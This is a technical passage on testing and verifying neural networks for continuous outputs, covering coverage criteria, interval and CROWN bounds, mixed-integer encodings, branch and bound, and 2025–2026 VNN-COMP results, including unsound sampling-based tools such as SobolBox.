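Software engineers often judge a set of tests by how much of the program it runs, such as the share of statements or branches. A neural network runs the same calculations for every input, so a single test would reach 100% on that measure. Researchers have proposed measuring what happens inside the network or how the inputs vary instead.

Neuron coverage, which the testing tool DeepXplore introduced in 2017, is the share of units whose output exceeds a threshold in at least one test. For the example network and a threshold of zero, tests at two opposite corners of the box together turn on the 20 units in the first layer. A third test on the lower slope of the bump, with an error of 0.1, turns on the one remaining unit. All three tests pass and give 100% coverage, even though the network fails on other inputs. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural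 Networks*, note that a few training inputs can be enough to reach full neuron coverage in real networks too.

Neuron coverage can still give a useful hint. After a million random tests, it would usually be 20 out of 21, and the uncovered unit is the one that produces the failure. But the correct output here is zero, so a tester would have little reason to suspect that unit.

Stricter criteria divide the range of each unit's output into sections and count how many sections the tests reach. The Airbus network has 330 units, so using 1,000 sections per unit gives 330,000 sections to cover. Each test covers one section per unit, so a thousand tests could in principle cover them all. As with Latin hypercube sampling, covering each range separately leaves most combinations untested. Sun and colleagues instead count pairs of units in adjacent layers, and look for two tests that show how a change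 in the first unit affects the second. Their criteria are harder to satisfy, but they still group infinitely many inputs together.

Testers can also count combinations of input ranges. If each of ten inputs has ten ranges, there are 4,500 combinations of two inputs' ranges, and a modest set of tests can include them all. But there are 10 billion combinations of all ten inputs' ranges, each of which is a cell of the input space. Even one random test in every cell would have at most a 29% chance of finding the example's failure region, because the region's volume is less than a third of a cell's.

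Images have too many pixels to combine in this way. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2023), in *Input Distribution Coverage*, first train a second network to summarise each input by a small number of features. In one of their data sets, images of 4,096 pixels vary in only five ways, such as position, size and rotation. Their method discards test inputs that look unlike the training data, divides each feature into ranges and counts the combinations of ranges that the remaining inputs cover. The filter prevents unrealistic inputs from raising the score, but it can also discard rare operating conditions and extreme combinations, so the tester has to check those separately.

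The evidence that higher coverage finds more faults is mixed. Dola and colleagues report a positive correlation between their measure and the number of fault-revealing inputs in a test set. Guo, Tao and colleagues reviewed 89 papers in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) and found no agreement on how to evaluate coverage criteria. Among the studies that generate new tests, 36 counted the inputs they produced, usually those that revealed errors, but only eight examined whether the coverage guidance made a difference. A tool that repeatedly changes inputs may find failures even without a coverage score. Much of this research also counts wrong labels from classifiers, so it gives only indirect evidence about continuous outputs.

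A criterion's score can also fall when tests are added. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) examines Neural Coverage, which measures how widely the units' outputs vary and how they vary together. If two tests give a unit outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. The criterion's designers proposed ignoring tests that lower the score, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, changing the order lowered the score by up to 10.42%. The score also has no maximum that a tester could use to decide when to stop.

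Kim and colleagues argue that a test set's coverage is different from its ability to reveal faults. A set of only difficult inputs may expose many failures but leave most ordinary behaviour untested. Coverage is therefore useful for finding neglected areas, but a high score is not good evidence that a network is correct.

### What a failed search supports

Suppose a million gradient searches from independent uniform starts all end without a counterexample. The zero-failure bound then shows, with 95% confidence, that at most about 3 in a million starts would lead this search to a failure. That is true of the example network, which still fails at c. The starting points are also ordinary Monte Carlo draws, so they support the usual 3/N limit on the failure probability. The steps taken from each start don't tighten that limit, and the searches don't put an upper limit on the error.

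Searches that choose each test from earlier results don't support even the 3/N limit, because their tests aren't independent draws. A zero estimate from multilevel splitting depends on how thoroughly the copies explored the inputs above each level. If they all gathered around a peak where the network passes, they could miss a failure elsewhere. Webb and colleagues add that counterexamples may lie in a region whose probability is below the stopping threshold.

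A tester can measure how good a search is by planting a known failure. They can add the example's 21-unit bump to a copy of the real network, centred at a random point, and count how often the search finds it. If the search finds 95 of 100 wide bumps and no narrow ones, then finding no bump in the original network is fairly good evidence against a wide bump of that shape, but no evidence against a narrow one.

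More searches improve the chance of finding a counterexample, but they can't check every input in a continuous domain. Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, explain that testing and gradient attacks check one input at a time, whereas a verifier can divide the domain into a finite number of parts and determine whether each contains a counterexample. To do that, it must bound the output over all the inputs in a part at once.

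## Bounding the output over every input in a region

Bound propagation runs a network on a range of values for each input instead of a single number, so it covers a whole box of inputs at once. Each layer turns the ranges it receives into ranges for the next layer, and the final range contains every output that any point in the box can produce. If a requirement limits the output to at most 0.5 and the final range ends at 0.4, every input in the box meets the requirement, including untested ones.

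A verifier tries to prove that a requirement holds for every input in a region, or to return a counterexample. It is sound if it never declares a false requirement proven, and complete if it always reaches a proof or a counterexample given enough time. Pham and Sun (2024), in *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression*, divide existing methods roughly into two groups. Exact methods are typically sound and complete but slow on large networks, while approximate methods are faster and generally sound but not complete.

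### Interval bounds

The simplest approximate method takes the worst case for each term of a weighted sum separately. Suppose a unit computes w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, and each xᵢ lies between lᵢ and uᵢ.

1. For the upper limit of the sum, use uᵢ where the weight wᵢ is positive and lᵢ where it is negative.
2. For the lower limit, do the opposite.
3. After a ReLU, replace any negative limit with zero, so that a range from l to u becomes a range from max(0, l) to max(0, u).

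A network with one input and three ReLU units shows how this works. The input x ranges from −2 to 2, and the output is

f(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − 2 · ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1).

The graph of f is a triangle that rises from 0 at x = −1 to 1 at x = 0 and falls back to 0 at x = 1, and f is 0 everywhere else. Suppose the output must never exceed 1.5. The function meets this requirement because its maximum is 1.

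| Unit | Range before the ReLU | Range after the ReLU | Weight in the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x + 1) | −1 to 3 | 0 to 3 | 1 |
| ReLU(x) | −2 to 2 | 0 to 2 | −2 |
| ReLU(x − 1) | −3 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 1 |

The upper limit of the output is 3 − 2 × 0 + 1 = 4, and the lower limit is 0 − 2 × 2 + 0 = −4. Both limits are valid, but they are much looser than the true range of 0 to 1, so the method fails to prove the requirement.

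The bounds are loose because the calculation does not account for all three units sharing the same x. The upper limit of 4 requires the first unit to be at 3 and the second at 0 for the same input, but the first reaches 3 only at x = 2, and the second is at 0 only when x is zero or negative.

Different weights can give a much better bound for the same function. The triangle also equals max(0, 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)). Each inner ReLU is at least 0, so the computed upper bound is 1, the triangle's true maximum. The looseness of the bound therefore depends on the weights that training produces as well as on the shape of the function. Relusplitter, a benchmark in the 2026 verification contest, uses this effect deliberately. Ladner and colleagues describe how it rewrites a network into an equivalent one that is harder to verify.

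Smaller boxes give tighter bounds. If the verifier keeps halving the range of x wherever the upper limit is above 1.5, it ends up with five pieces, one from −2 to 0 and four of width 0.5 between 0 and 2. The limit is at most 1.5 on every piece, which proves that the requirement holds.

### Two lines around an undecided ReLU

Linear relaxation keeps some of the dependence on x that interval bounds lose. The method CROWN, from 2018, does this by enclosing each ReLU between two straight lines. If a unit's range before the ReLU is entirely positive or entirely negative, the unit is decided, and one line describes it exactly. If the range runs from a negative l to a positive u, the unit is undecided, and its output satisfies

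αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

where z is the value before the ReLU and α is any number from 0 to 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph over the range, and the lower line passes through zero with slope α.

CROWN substitutes these lines into the formula for the output and works back towards the inputs. To get an upper bound, it uses the upper line for terms with positive weights and the lower line for terms with negative weights. The result is a linear function of the inputs, whose largest value over a box is easy to calculate.

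In the triangle network, the upper lines for the first and third units are 0.75x + 1.5 and 0.25x + 0.5. The middle unit has a negative weight, so it uses the lower line αx. Adding the three terms gives

f(x) ≤ 2 + (1 − 2α)x.

With α = 0 or α = 1, the largest value between −2 and 2 is 4, no better than the interval bound. With α = 0.5, the terms in x cancel and the bound is 2. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, uses gradient ascent to find good slopes for the units of a large network. In this example, no slope gives a bound below 2, so the relaxation still can't prove the limit of 1.5.

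When the bounds are tight enough, comparing them can prove a requirement directly. Pham and Sun use DeepPoly, another approximate verifier, on one of the ACAS Xu networks for aircraft collision avoidance. For every input in a given box, the first of the five outputs is below 1.76 and the third is above 2.04, so the first output is never the largest, as required.

Proving that a network is stable over a whole domain requires bounding the difference between its outputs on two inputs. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, consider the requirement that any two inputs within a distance ε have outputs within δ of each other. In the triangle network, take two inputs at most 0.1 apart. Computing the exact range of each output separately gives 0 to 1 for both, which only shows that the outputs differ by at most 1. Tracking the difference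 through the network gives a tighter bound. A ReLU never increases a difference, so the three units contribute at most 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, and the outputs differ by at most 0.4, though the true maximum is 0.1.

### One yes/no variable per undecided unit

Mixed-integer programming describes the network exactly. It introduces a variable a for each undecided unit, which is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. If z is the value before the ReLU, the unit's output y must satisfy four conditions:

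- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ u · a
- y ≤ z − l · (1 − a)

When a = 1, the second and fourth conditions force y to equal z, and when a = 0, the first and third force y to be 0. The network's other calculations are already linear, so a standard solver can search for the largest output over the box. For the triangle network, it returns 1, the true maximum.

The three undecided units have eight possible on-off patterns, but only four occur for some x. A solver avoids checking every pattern by first allowing a to take any value between 0 and 1. The last two conditions then reduce to y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), which is the upper line from the linear relaxation. If this looser problem shows that a group of patterns can't improve on the best output found so far, the solver discards the whole group.

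Tight ranges for the units leave fewer units undecided and bring the upper lines closer to the true values, so α,β-CROWN calculates these ranges before it passes a problem to the solver. It does this only for smaller networks.

A related approach postpones deciding whether each unit is on or off. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) represents each unit by two variables, its values before and after the ReLU. The algorithm first allows these values to violate the ReLU equation, then corrects the violations one at a time. It considers the on and off cases separately only when these corrections are not enough. Earlier dedicated tools had handled networks with 10 to 20 hidden units, whereas Reluplex proved several requirements of ACAS Xu networks with 300.

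### Branch and bound

Most current verifiers combine fast bounds with a search that splits difficult problems.

1. Bound the output over the whole region, and stop if this proves the requirement.
2. If it doesn't, run the network on the input where the bound suggests a failure. Stop if the input really fails.
3. If the input passes, split the problem in two and repeat these steps for each half.
4. Continue until every part is proven or one of them produces a counterexample.

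In the triangle network, the relaxation gives a bound of 2 for the whole range. If the verifier splits the range at x = 0, the middle unit is either always active or always inactive on each side. The upper bound becomes 1 − 0.5x on the right and 1 + 0.5x on the left. Neither exceeds 1 on its own side, so the proof needs only two pieces, compared with five using interval bounds.

The split at x = 0 divides the input's range and also separates the middle unit's on and off cases. In larger networks, these are different strategies. Halving the range of one input tightens the ranges of all the units that depend on it. Fixing the state of one unit removes the approximation at that unit and adds one condition without changing the input box. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes PyRAT, a verifier that can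 split inputs on smaller problems and ReLU states on larger ReLU networks.

Splitting the states of n units ends after at most 2ⁿ cases, each a linear problem that can be solved exactly because every unit's state is fixed, but splitting the inputs may never end. Suppose the triangle network, whose maximum output is exactly 1, is required never to exceed 1. For inputs from 0 to w, the interval bound on the output is 1 + w, which stays above 1 however small w becomes.

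The order in which the verifier examines the parts matters if the requirement is false. Zhang and colleagues work through a network with two inputs whose output must be at least −2.5. The first lower bound falls short of the requirement by 2.1, but the input suggested as a counterexample satisfies it. After a split, the bounds for the two halves fall short by 2.0 and 1.8. Starting with the half that falls short by 2.0 leads to a real counterexample in two fewer visits than taking the halves in order of arrival.

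Across 690 problems on image classifiers, choosing which parts to check first made verification up to 80 times faster. The speedup was largest when the requirement was false. If no counterexample exists, the verifier still has to check every part, so the order makes little difference.

Choosing well which unit to split can also help with true requirements. Trying every candidate would take too long, so verifiers estimate how much each unit's approximation loosens the final bound. Fukuda and colleagues apply this idea to pairs of runs, treating positive and negative differences at a unit as separate cases. Their method is still incomplete, but it settled more problems than splitting the units of each run individually.

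### Finding the bump in ten dimensions

The ten-input example network from earlier sections has an error of 1 at an unknown point c and a failure region that occupies about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ of the input box. A verifier that uses interval bounds and halves the box can find a failure almost at once.

The network computes each difference |xᵢ − cᵢ| as ReLU(xᵢ − cᵢ) + ReLU(cᵢ − xᵢ). Over a range from lᵢ to uᵢ, the lower limits of these two terms add up to the distance from cᵢ to the range, which is zero if the range contains cᵢ. The upper bound on the error over a box is therefore

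max(0, 1 − 2.5 × the sum of those ten distances).

This bound is exact. It equals 1 for a box that contains c and is lower for every other box.

The verifier starts with the full box, runs the network at its midpoint and halves the longest side. It then repeats this with whichever box has the highest upper bound. That is always the box containing c, so the search never spends a step anywhere else. (If c lies exactly on a cut, two boxes tie, and the verifier can take the smaller of any tied boxes.)

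After 40 halvings, every side of the box is 1/16 long. The midpoint may still be 1/32 away from c in each coordinate, which adds up to 0.31, and a failure requires a total below 0.2. Eight more halvings reduce the largest possible total to 0.19, so the verifier reaches a failing midpoint after at most 48 halvings. If every coordinate of c is 0.43, it takes 28 halvings, and the error at that midpoint is 0.575.

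The search calculates fewer than 100 pairs of box bounds and midpoint outputs, while random testing needs roughly 10¹¹ draws. The verifier needs far fewer calculations because it uses the weights and constants, including the constants that encode c.

This example suits interval bounds because each input has its own pair of units and the weights happen to give an exact upper bound, as in the second version of the triangle network. A trained network mixes its inputs in every unit, so many boxes without failures would have upper bounds above the limit, and the verifier would have to split those too. Proving that a requirement holds is also harder than this search, which ends at the first failing input, because a proof has to cover every box.

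### Why exact verification can take exponentially long

When a verifier splits the region into smaller boxes, the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, as the number of points does in dense sampling. If the bounds become tight enough only when each side is an eighth of its original length, ten inputs give 8¹⁰, or about a billion boxes, and the Airbus network's 216 inputs give about 10¹⁹⁵. These are worst cases, because a verifier can often settle large boxes without splitting them further, but it isn't guaranteed to.

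Splitting on ReLU states makes the number of sub-problems depend on the number of undecided units instead of the number of inputs. Katz and colleagues note that directly encoding n units can lead to 2ⁿ sub-problems, and that this also happens in practice.

Katz and colleagues state that verifying even simple properties is NP-complete. Verification is therefore NP-hard, like computing a Lipschitz constant exactly, but a failure is easy to confirm once found.

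Given the right on-off pattern, a linear program can quickly find an input that has that pattern and violates the requirement. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, point out a gap in the simpler argument of guessing the failing input directly. A real number may have infinitely many digits, so the argument also needs a limit on how many digits are necessary. An extended version of their paper, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), proves such a limit directly.

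The proof of NP-hardness encodes 3-SAT logic puzzles as ReLU networks. Solving a 3-SAT puzzle means deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r".

1. Give each logical variable an input between 0 and 1, where 1 means true.
2. For the clause "p or q or not r", add the unit ReLU(r − p − q). When the inputs are all 0 or 1, this equals 1 if the clause fails and 0 otherwise.
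3. For each variable, compute ReLU(p) − ReLU(2p − 1). Between 0 and 1, this is zero only at the two ends, so it rules out values such as 0.5.
4. Ask the verifier whether any input makes all these quantities zero.

Such an input exists only if the puzzle has a solution, so a fast verifier for all ReLU networks would solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly. Sälzer and Lange prove that verification is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and simple requirements, and under minimal conditions on the weights.

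These results concern worst-case networks, and many real ones are easier to verify. In the 2026 contest, four verifiers even solved all 100 networks built from random 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables.

### What a proof leaves out

A mathematical proof usually treats the network as a function of real numbers, but the computer that runs it rounds after every operation. In common 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 equals 0, because the format can't represent 100,000,001. Doing the subtraction first gives the correct answer, 1. Two programs that add the same terms in a different order can therefore give slightly different outputs, and an output just inside the limit on one machine may fall outside it on another.

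Ladner and colleagues explain how this led to contradictory results in earlier contests. The organisers accepted counterexamples that met the conditions only to within a small tolerance, so one verifier could prove a requirement while another returned an accepted counterexample to it. In 2026, an input had to satisfy the stated conditions exactly, and the organisers recalculated the output with one fixed program. If the output missed the failure condition by at most 0.0001, the tool that returned the counterexample received full points, but its result could not count against a tool that had proven the requirement. The organisers acknowledge that using a fixed program only makes borderline cases reproducible, because that program also rounds.

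A verifier can account for rounding error in its own calculations by always rounding upper bounds up and lower bounds down. PyRAT's developers say it is sound for floating-point arithmetic when it runs on ordinary processors. To extend a guarantee to the deployed network, engineers must also bound the rounding error of the software and hardware that will run it.

A proof covers only the stated requirement and domain. If a verifier proves that a network's estimate of braking distance always lies between 0 and 5,000 metres, the estimate can still be badly wrong within that range. Proving a limit on the error also requires a description of the correct answer that the verifier can bound, such as a physical model of braking. The proof also doesn't apply if a broken sensor sends the network a reading outside the domain.

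The proof also applies to only one set of weights. Pham and Sun warn that retraining is likely to break a verified property. They keep a certificate with the network that lists the proven range of every unit, and they adjust the retraining so that the new weights keep the units within those ranges. In their experiments, this preserved all the verified properties. A second party can also check the certificate one layer at a time without repeating the original search.

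### What verifiers could prove in 2026

The annual contest VNN-COMP gives the broadest comparison of verifiers. In 2026, its regular part contained 3,373 queries, each pairing one network with one requirement and a time limit. α,β-CROWN came first, as it had in 2025. It settled 3,164 queries, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108, ahead of PyRAT with 2,679.

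Vibecheck was a new entry that Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created over two months. Claude Code, an AI coding tool, wrote much of it, mostly using Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Vibecheck combines established methods, including intervals, optimised CROWN slopes and mixed-integer programming, with a branch-and-bound solver that runs on graphics processors. The contest recorded no incorrect answers from it in the regular part.

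Three of the benchmarks contain networks that predict continuous quantities for practical applications. The power-flow networks predict how to operate an electricity grid, and the requirements limit how far the predictions may violate constraints on power and voltage. The contest's original format couldn't express sines and cosines, so the designers built the networks to calculate these violations themselves. The remaining-useful-life networks are the three from Collins Aerospace. The third benchmark includes learned database indexes, which predict where a record is stored, and networks that estimate the size of query results or choose the quality of streamed video. Its networks must keep their prediction error within a limit or be monotonic.

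The table shows the share of queries that each of the top four verifiers settled. It includes two more benchmarks with continuous outputs, ACAS Xu and a set of safety certificates for control systems.

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Inputs | Queries | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT | NeuralSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power flow | 4,000 to 680,000 | 22 to 402 | 69 | 98.6% | 95.7% | 58.0% | 69.6% |
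| Remaining useful life | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 62 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Database indexes and related networks | 33,000 to 37 million | 1 to 308 | 194 | 100% | 94.8% | 84.0% | 62.4% |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.4% |
| Safety certificates | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | 12 | 100% | 100% | 91.7% | 100% |

The ACAS Xu results show how much verifiers have improved. When Katz and colleagues first checked these networks, some queries took days and some never finished. In 2026, three verifiers settled all 186 queries with a limit of about two minutes per query.

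Ladner and colleagues note that most benchmarks cover either small regions around data points or part of the domain, so high shares for networks with hundreds of inputs don't mean that the verifiers covered boxes that are wide in hundreds of dimensions. In the remaining-useful-life benchmark, the stability requirements change only 2 to 16 inputs around a recorded point and hold the others fixed. The power-flow queries vary the loads around one known operating state. The safety certificates are an exception because their requirements apply to the entire bounded state space, but those networks have at most six inputs.

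For the same reason, the number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN settled all 18 queries on an image classifier with 138 million parameters, though some of those queries allowed only one pixel to change. It left 2,994 of 60,000 stability queries (5%) unsolved on six much smaller image classifiers, even though their training was designed to make proofs easier. The share was 14% on the worst of these networks. Each query had a limit of 1,000 seconds, and the unsolved queries alone used more than 800 hours of computing time.

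The contest results also depend on how the organisers check answers. They can run the network on a counterexample, but they accept a claimed proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. On one set of image classifiers, a verifier called ACT claimed proofs for all 200 queries, while the next best claimed 123. The designers had already removed most queries with counterexamples from that set, so a false proof could easily go unnoticed. Vibecheck's clean record is also limited reassurance, because it shows only that no other tool exposed a false proof.

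SoundnessBench, another part of the contest, tests this with counterexamples that its designers hid from gradient searches. α,β-CROWN found 45 valid counterexamples in the benchmark's 60 queries, and Vibecheck found 39. SuperSimple, a basic tool that runs a projected gradient search and then tries CROWN bounds without splitting, found none. α,β-CROWN also gave one incorrect answer on this benchmark, its only one in the regular part of the contest. The organisers hope eventually to require every verifier to output a proof that an independent program can check.

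## Sampling and proof compared on the same networks

Ducoffe and colleagues replaced random sampling with a sequence of gradient attacks and verifiers to check the local stability of Airbus's load-to-stress networks. They checked 1,000 test points distributed like the training data, allowing each of the 216 loads to vary by up to 5%.

### Airbus's load-to-stress networks

The checks run in order of cost.

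1. A projected gradient search tries to push each stress above its upper limit or below its lower one, taking 20 steps per attempt. One success refutes stability at that point.
2. CROWN, which encloses the network between linear bounds, tries to prove stability at the points that survive.
3. A mixed-integer solver, which can decide every case exactly, takes whatever is left, with a limit of five minutes per point.

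Ducoffe and colleagues trained five networks for 2 to 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data) and published detailed results for two of them.

| | 2 epochs | 500 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Points that gradient search refuted | 442 | 448 |
| Points that CROWN proved stable | 554 | 529 |
| Points that the solver proved stable | 4 | 23 |
| Time for all three steps | 16.6 seconds | 320 seconds |
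| Time for search and solver without CROWN | 19.8 seconds | 580 seconds |
| Time for the solver alone | 267 seconds | 1,091 seconds |

The solver found no failure at any point where the gradient search had found none. On these two networks, the search therefore missed no unstable points, and the proofs were needed only to show that the other points were stable. However, the networks were research prototypes that failed at almost half of their test points, and Ducoffe and colleagues expect that more stable networks may need more advanced attacks.

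Longer training made the network's stability harder to prove without making the network more stable. CROWN left 23 points undecided on the 500-epoch network, compared with 4 on the network trained for less time, and those 23 points took 307 of the 320 seconds.

Ducoffe and colleagues don't report how many of the unstable points random sampling would have found. A simplified case suggests why it could do badly. Suppose a stress depends linearly on all 216 loads, and changing any one load by its full 5% changes the stress by one unit. If every load moves in its worst direction, the stress increases by 216 units. In a uniform random draw, most of the changes cancel out, and the typical change in stress is only √(216/3), or about 8.5 units. The largest increase in a million draws would be around 41 units. If the limit were an increase of 108 units, the worst case would be twice the limit, but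 a random draw would have less than a 1 in 10³⁸ chance of exceeding it. A gradient search would move all the loads in their worst directions together.

Random sampling does much better when a few loads dominate. With five equally important loads and the limit again set at half the worst case, about 1 draw in 40 would exceed it. The real networks could be closer to either case, so the calculation can't replace a measured detection rate.

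The study also relies on sampling. It proves or refutes stability for every input inside each small box, but the 1,000 boxes cover almost none of the domain. If each load ranged from −1 to 1, a box would span at most 5% of the range of each load, and all the boxes together would cover at most about 1 part in 10²⁷⁸ of the domain. If the test points are independent draws from the operating distribution, we can estimate from them that 44% of operating points are unstable, give or take 3 percentage points, but we can't tell which points outside the boxes are stable.

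### SobolBox in the 2025 contest

The verification contest VNN-COMP gives a more direct comparison, because one of its entrants relies on sampling. SobolBox, written by Sarthak Das of the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar, uses only the network's inputs and outputs. In the 2025 version, it ran the network on a Sobol sample and then used a local optimiser to push the highest outputs higher and the lowest ones lower. It took the resulting extremes as the output range. (BoxRL-NNV, a related tool by Das, starts from a Latin hypercube sample instead.)

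If this range stays within the permitted limits, SobolBox reports the requirement as proven. But the range comes only from inputs the tool tried, so the true range may be wider. Das calls these verdicts "high-confidence but unsound".

SobolBox came last of seven tools in the 2025 contest. Kaulen and colleagues list 55 of its results as incorrect or lacking a counterexample, compared with 5 for NeuralSAT, 2 for CORA and none for the other four tools. They scored the contest under a strict rule and a tolerant one. Under the strict rule, a counterexample counts against another tool's proof only if it violates the requirement, with no margin for error, when the organisers run it. The tolerant rule also accepts an input that misses a violation by up to one millionth.

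The table compares SobolBox with α,β-CROWN, the winning verifier, on nine benchmarks. It leaves out the database networks, where no tool found a counterexample.

| Benchmark | Inputs | Queries that α,β-CROWN refuted | Queries that SobolBox refuted | SobolBox errors, strict rule | SobolBox errors, tolerant rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice networks | 2 | 17 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Aircraft taxiing controllers | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
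| Safety certificates | 2 to 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Image generators | 5 | 12 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 47 | 43 | 1 | 1 |
| Sentence classifiers | 30 | 647 | 215 | 21 | 403 |
| Logic puzzles | 2 to 100 | 50 | 10 | 33 | 33 |
| Power flow | 22 to 402 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Remaining useful life | 400 to 800 | 23 | 15 | 0 | 0 |

On the five benchmarks with at most six inputs, SobolBox refuted 77 queries and α,β-CROWN refuted 83. On the other four, which have more inputs, SobolBox refuted 243 and α,β-CROWN refuted 725. The wider gap is consistent with samples covering the input space more thinly as the number of inputs grows, but the benchmarks also differ in other ways. The sentence classifiers account for most of the 725, and many of the remaining-useful-life queries vary only 2 to 16 inputs. SobolBox also adds optimisation to its sampling, so these figures are not detection rates for plain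 random testing.

### Why 382 proofs disappeared

SobolBox's "proven" verdicts fell from 1,122 under the strict rule to 740 under the tolerant one. The whole drop of 382 comes from the sentence classifiers, which are small networks that sort sentences into two classes. Each query checks whether every point in a 30-dimensional box belongs to the positive class.

α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 of these queries, with 433 proofs and 647 counterexamples. Four other verifiers each found at least 636 counterexamples. SobolBox nevertheless received credit for 795 proofs under the strict rule. If α,β-CROWN's results are right, at least 362 of those proofs were false.

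The strict rule credited SobolBox with 382 proofs that the tolerant rule counted as errors, and the difference came from rounding. Many counterexamples lay so close to the limit that they violated the requirement on the computer that found them but narrowly met it when the organisers ran them again. Under the strict rule, the tools that found these inputs kept their points, but the organisers did not count the inputs against SobolBox. The tolerant rule counted them, which raised SobolBox's error count from 55 to 437.

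Some of these requirements could be true, because the tolerance can make a true requirement look false. But a search often stops at the first violation it finds, so a narrow violation doesn't mean that the worst violation in the box is narrow. No other tool reported more than 433 proofs on these networks, so it is unlikely that hundreds of these requirements are borderline but true.

The 33 errors on the logic puzzles probably have a different cause. Half of these 100 queries are true, so if SobolBox had declared a proof whenever it missed a failure, some of those proofs should have been correct and earned credit, but it received none. SobolBox more likely returned invalid counterexamples. A valid one must set every input to exactly 0 or 1, and an optimiser could easily stop at a value such as 0.9999. The published totals combine wrong verdicts with missing counterexamples, so they don't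 show which error occurred.

### When an unsound verdict is usually right

SobolBox settled 83% of the queries on the power-flow networks, coming second to α,β-CROWN, and no tool contradicted its 54 "proven" verdicts. The lack of contradictions is limited evidence for its method, because 58 of the 63 power-flow queries that α,β-CROWN settled were true. A program that always printed "proven" would have been right on 92% of those 63.

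The designers also adjusted the power-flow queries so that a simple gradient search did not find counterexamples. This removed many easy failures and raised the share of requirements that hold. The sentence classifiers are a harder test for an unsound tool because 60% of their queries have counterexamples.

Another entrant, NNV, had the same problem with large image classifiers. NNV normally computes sets that contain every possible output, but it can also use conformal prediction, which runs the network on random inputs and ranks the results to set bounds on the output. These bounds hold only with a stated probability, but NNV's developers say the method scales better to large networks.

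In 2025, NNV reported 190 of 200 requirements on one set of image classifiers as proven, compared with 100 for α,β-CROWN. This put NNV first on that benchmark under the strict rule. But α,β-CROWN had found counterexamples to 29 of the requirements, so at most 171 could be true. Under the tolerant rule, the organisers marked 19 of NNV's verdicts as errors, and its score on the benchmark dropped to zero. Kaulen and colleagues don't state which of NNV's methods produced these verdicts, but conformal prediction is a plausible source because the networks are large. If so, NNV wrongly reported probabilistic guarantees as proofs for every input.

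### SobolBox in 2026

Das changed the search for the 2026 contest. SobolBox now checks the Sobol sample for failures before optimising. It then uses a swarm of moving points to look for extremes across the whole box, refines the best ones locally and searches around them for violations. This relies on the premise that failures are most likely near the highest and lowest outputs. For networks with binary inputs and outputs, a separate search mode can return counterexamples but never reports a proof.

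Ladner and colleagues rank SobolBox 12th of 13 tools, with 204 "proven" verdicts, 355 counterexamples and 2 errors. Both errors were on a benchmark of image generators with five inputs, where SobolBox answered all 21 queries. The two leading verifiers each found counterexamples to 12 of those queries and SobolBox found them for 10, so its errors were probably on the two queries where it missed a counterexample.

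The drop from 55 errors to 2 is hard to interpret, partly because the organisers changed the rules. Borderline cases like those of 2025 would again have gone unpenalised under the 2026 rule for near misses. SobolBox also made far fewer claims. ACAS Xu and the image generators account for 124 of its 204 credited proofs, leaving at most 80 for all the other benchmarks. In 2025, it received credit for 795 proofs on the sentence classifiers alone.

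Several tools designed to give real proofs had more errors than SobolBox in 2026, including NeuralSAT with 94 and nnenum with 58. Agate, a newcomer, had 955, which its author blames on a late bug that produced invalid counterexamples. A sound method can therefore still give wrong answers if the program has bugs. A programmer can fix those bugs, but SobolBox's "proven" verdict would be unsound even in a program without any.

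### Proving a limit on a fuel gauge's error

The requirement for the fuel-gauge network described earlier limits its error, so a proof has to cover the physical model as well as the network. Sidrane and colleagues bound the model's nonlinear formulas above and below with piecewise linear ones. They then put these bounds and the network into a single mixed-integer program. The solver searches for the combination of fuel mass, aircraft position, air pressure and sensor noise that makes the error largest.

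The enclosure affects the answer. For example, suppose the fuel mass m is between 0 and 1 and the sensor reading is m².

1. Split the range of m into two equal pieces and draw a straight line between the ends of the curve on each piece. The lines lie above the curve by at most 0.0625.
2. Draw a second pair of lines 0.0625 below the first. The curve now lies inside a band.
3. Let the solver choose any reading inside the band.

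The band contains every correct pair of mass and reading, so the solver can't miss a real error. But it also contains physically impossible pairs, which can raise the proven limit above the largest real error. If the network's estimate changes by at most 2 per unit of reading, the excess is at most 0.125. Splitting the range into four pieces reduces this to about 0.03, but each new piece adds another case for the solver to check.

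The true maximum error lies between the largest sampled error and the proven limit. If the largest sampled error were 0.04 and the solver proved a limit of 0.07, the network would fail a requirement that the error not exceed 0.03 and meet one of 0.10, but a requirement of 0.05 would remain undecided.

The engineer can narrow this gap from both ends. A finer enclosure may lower the proven limit. Testing the solver's worst case can raise the sampled maximum. To do this, the engineer takes the mass and flight conditions the solver found, calculates the correct readings and runs the network on them.

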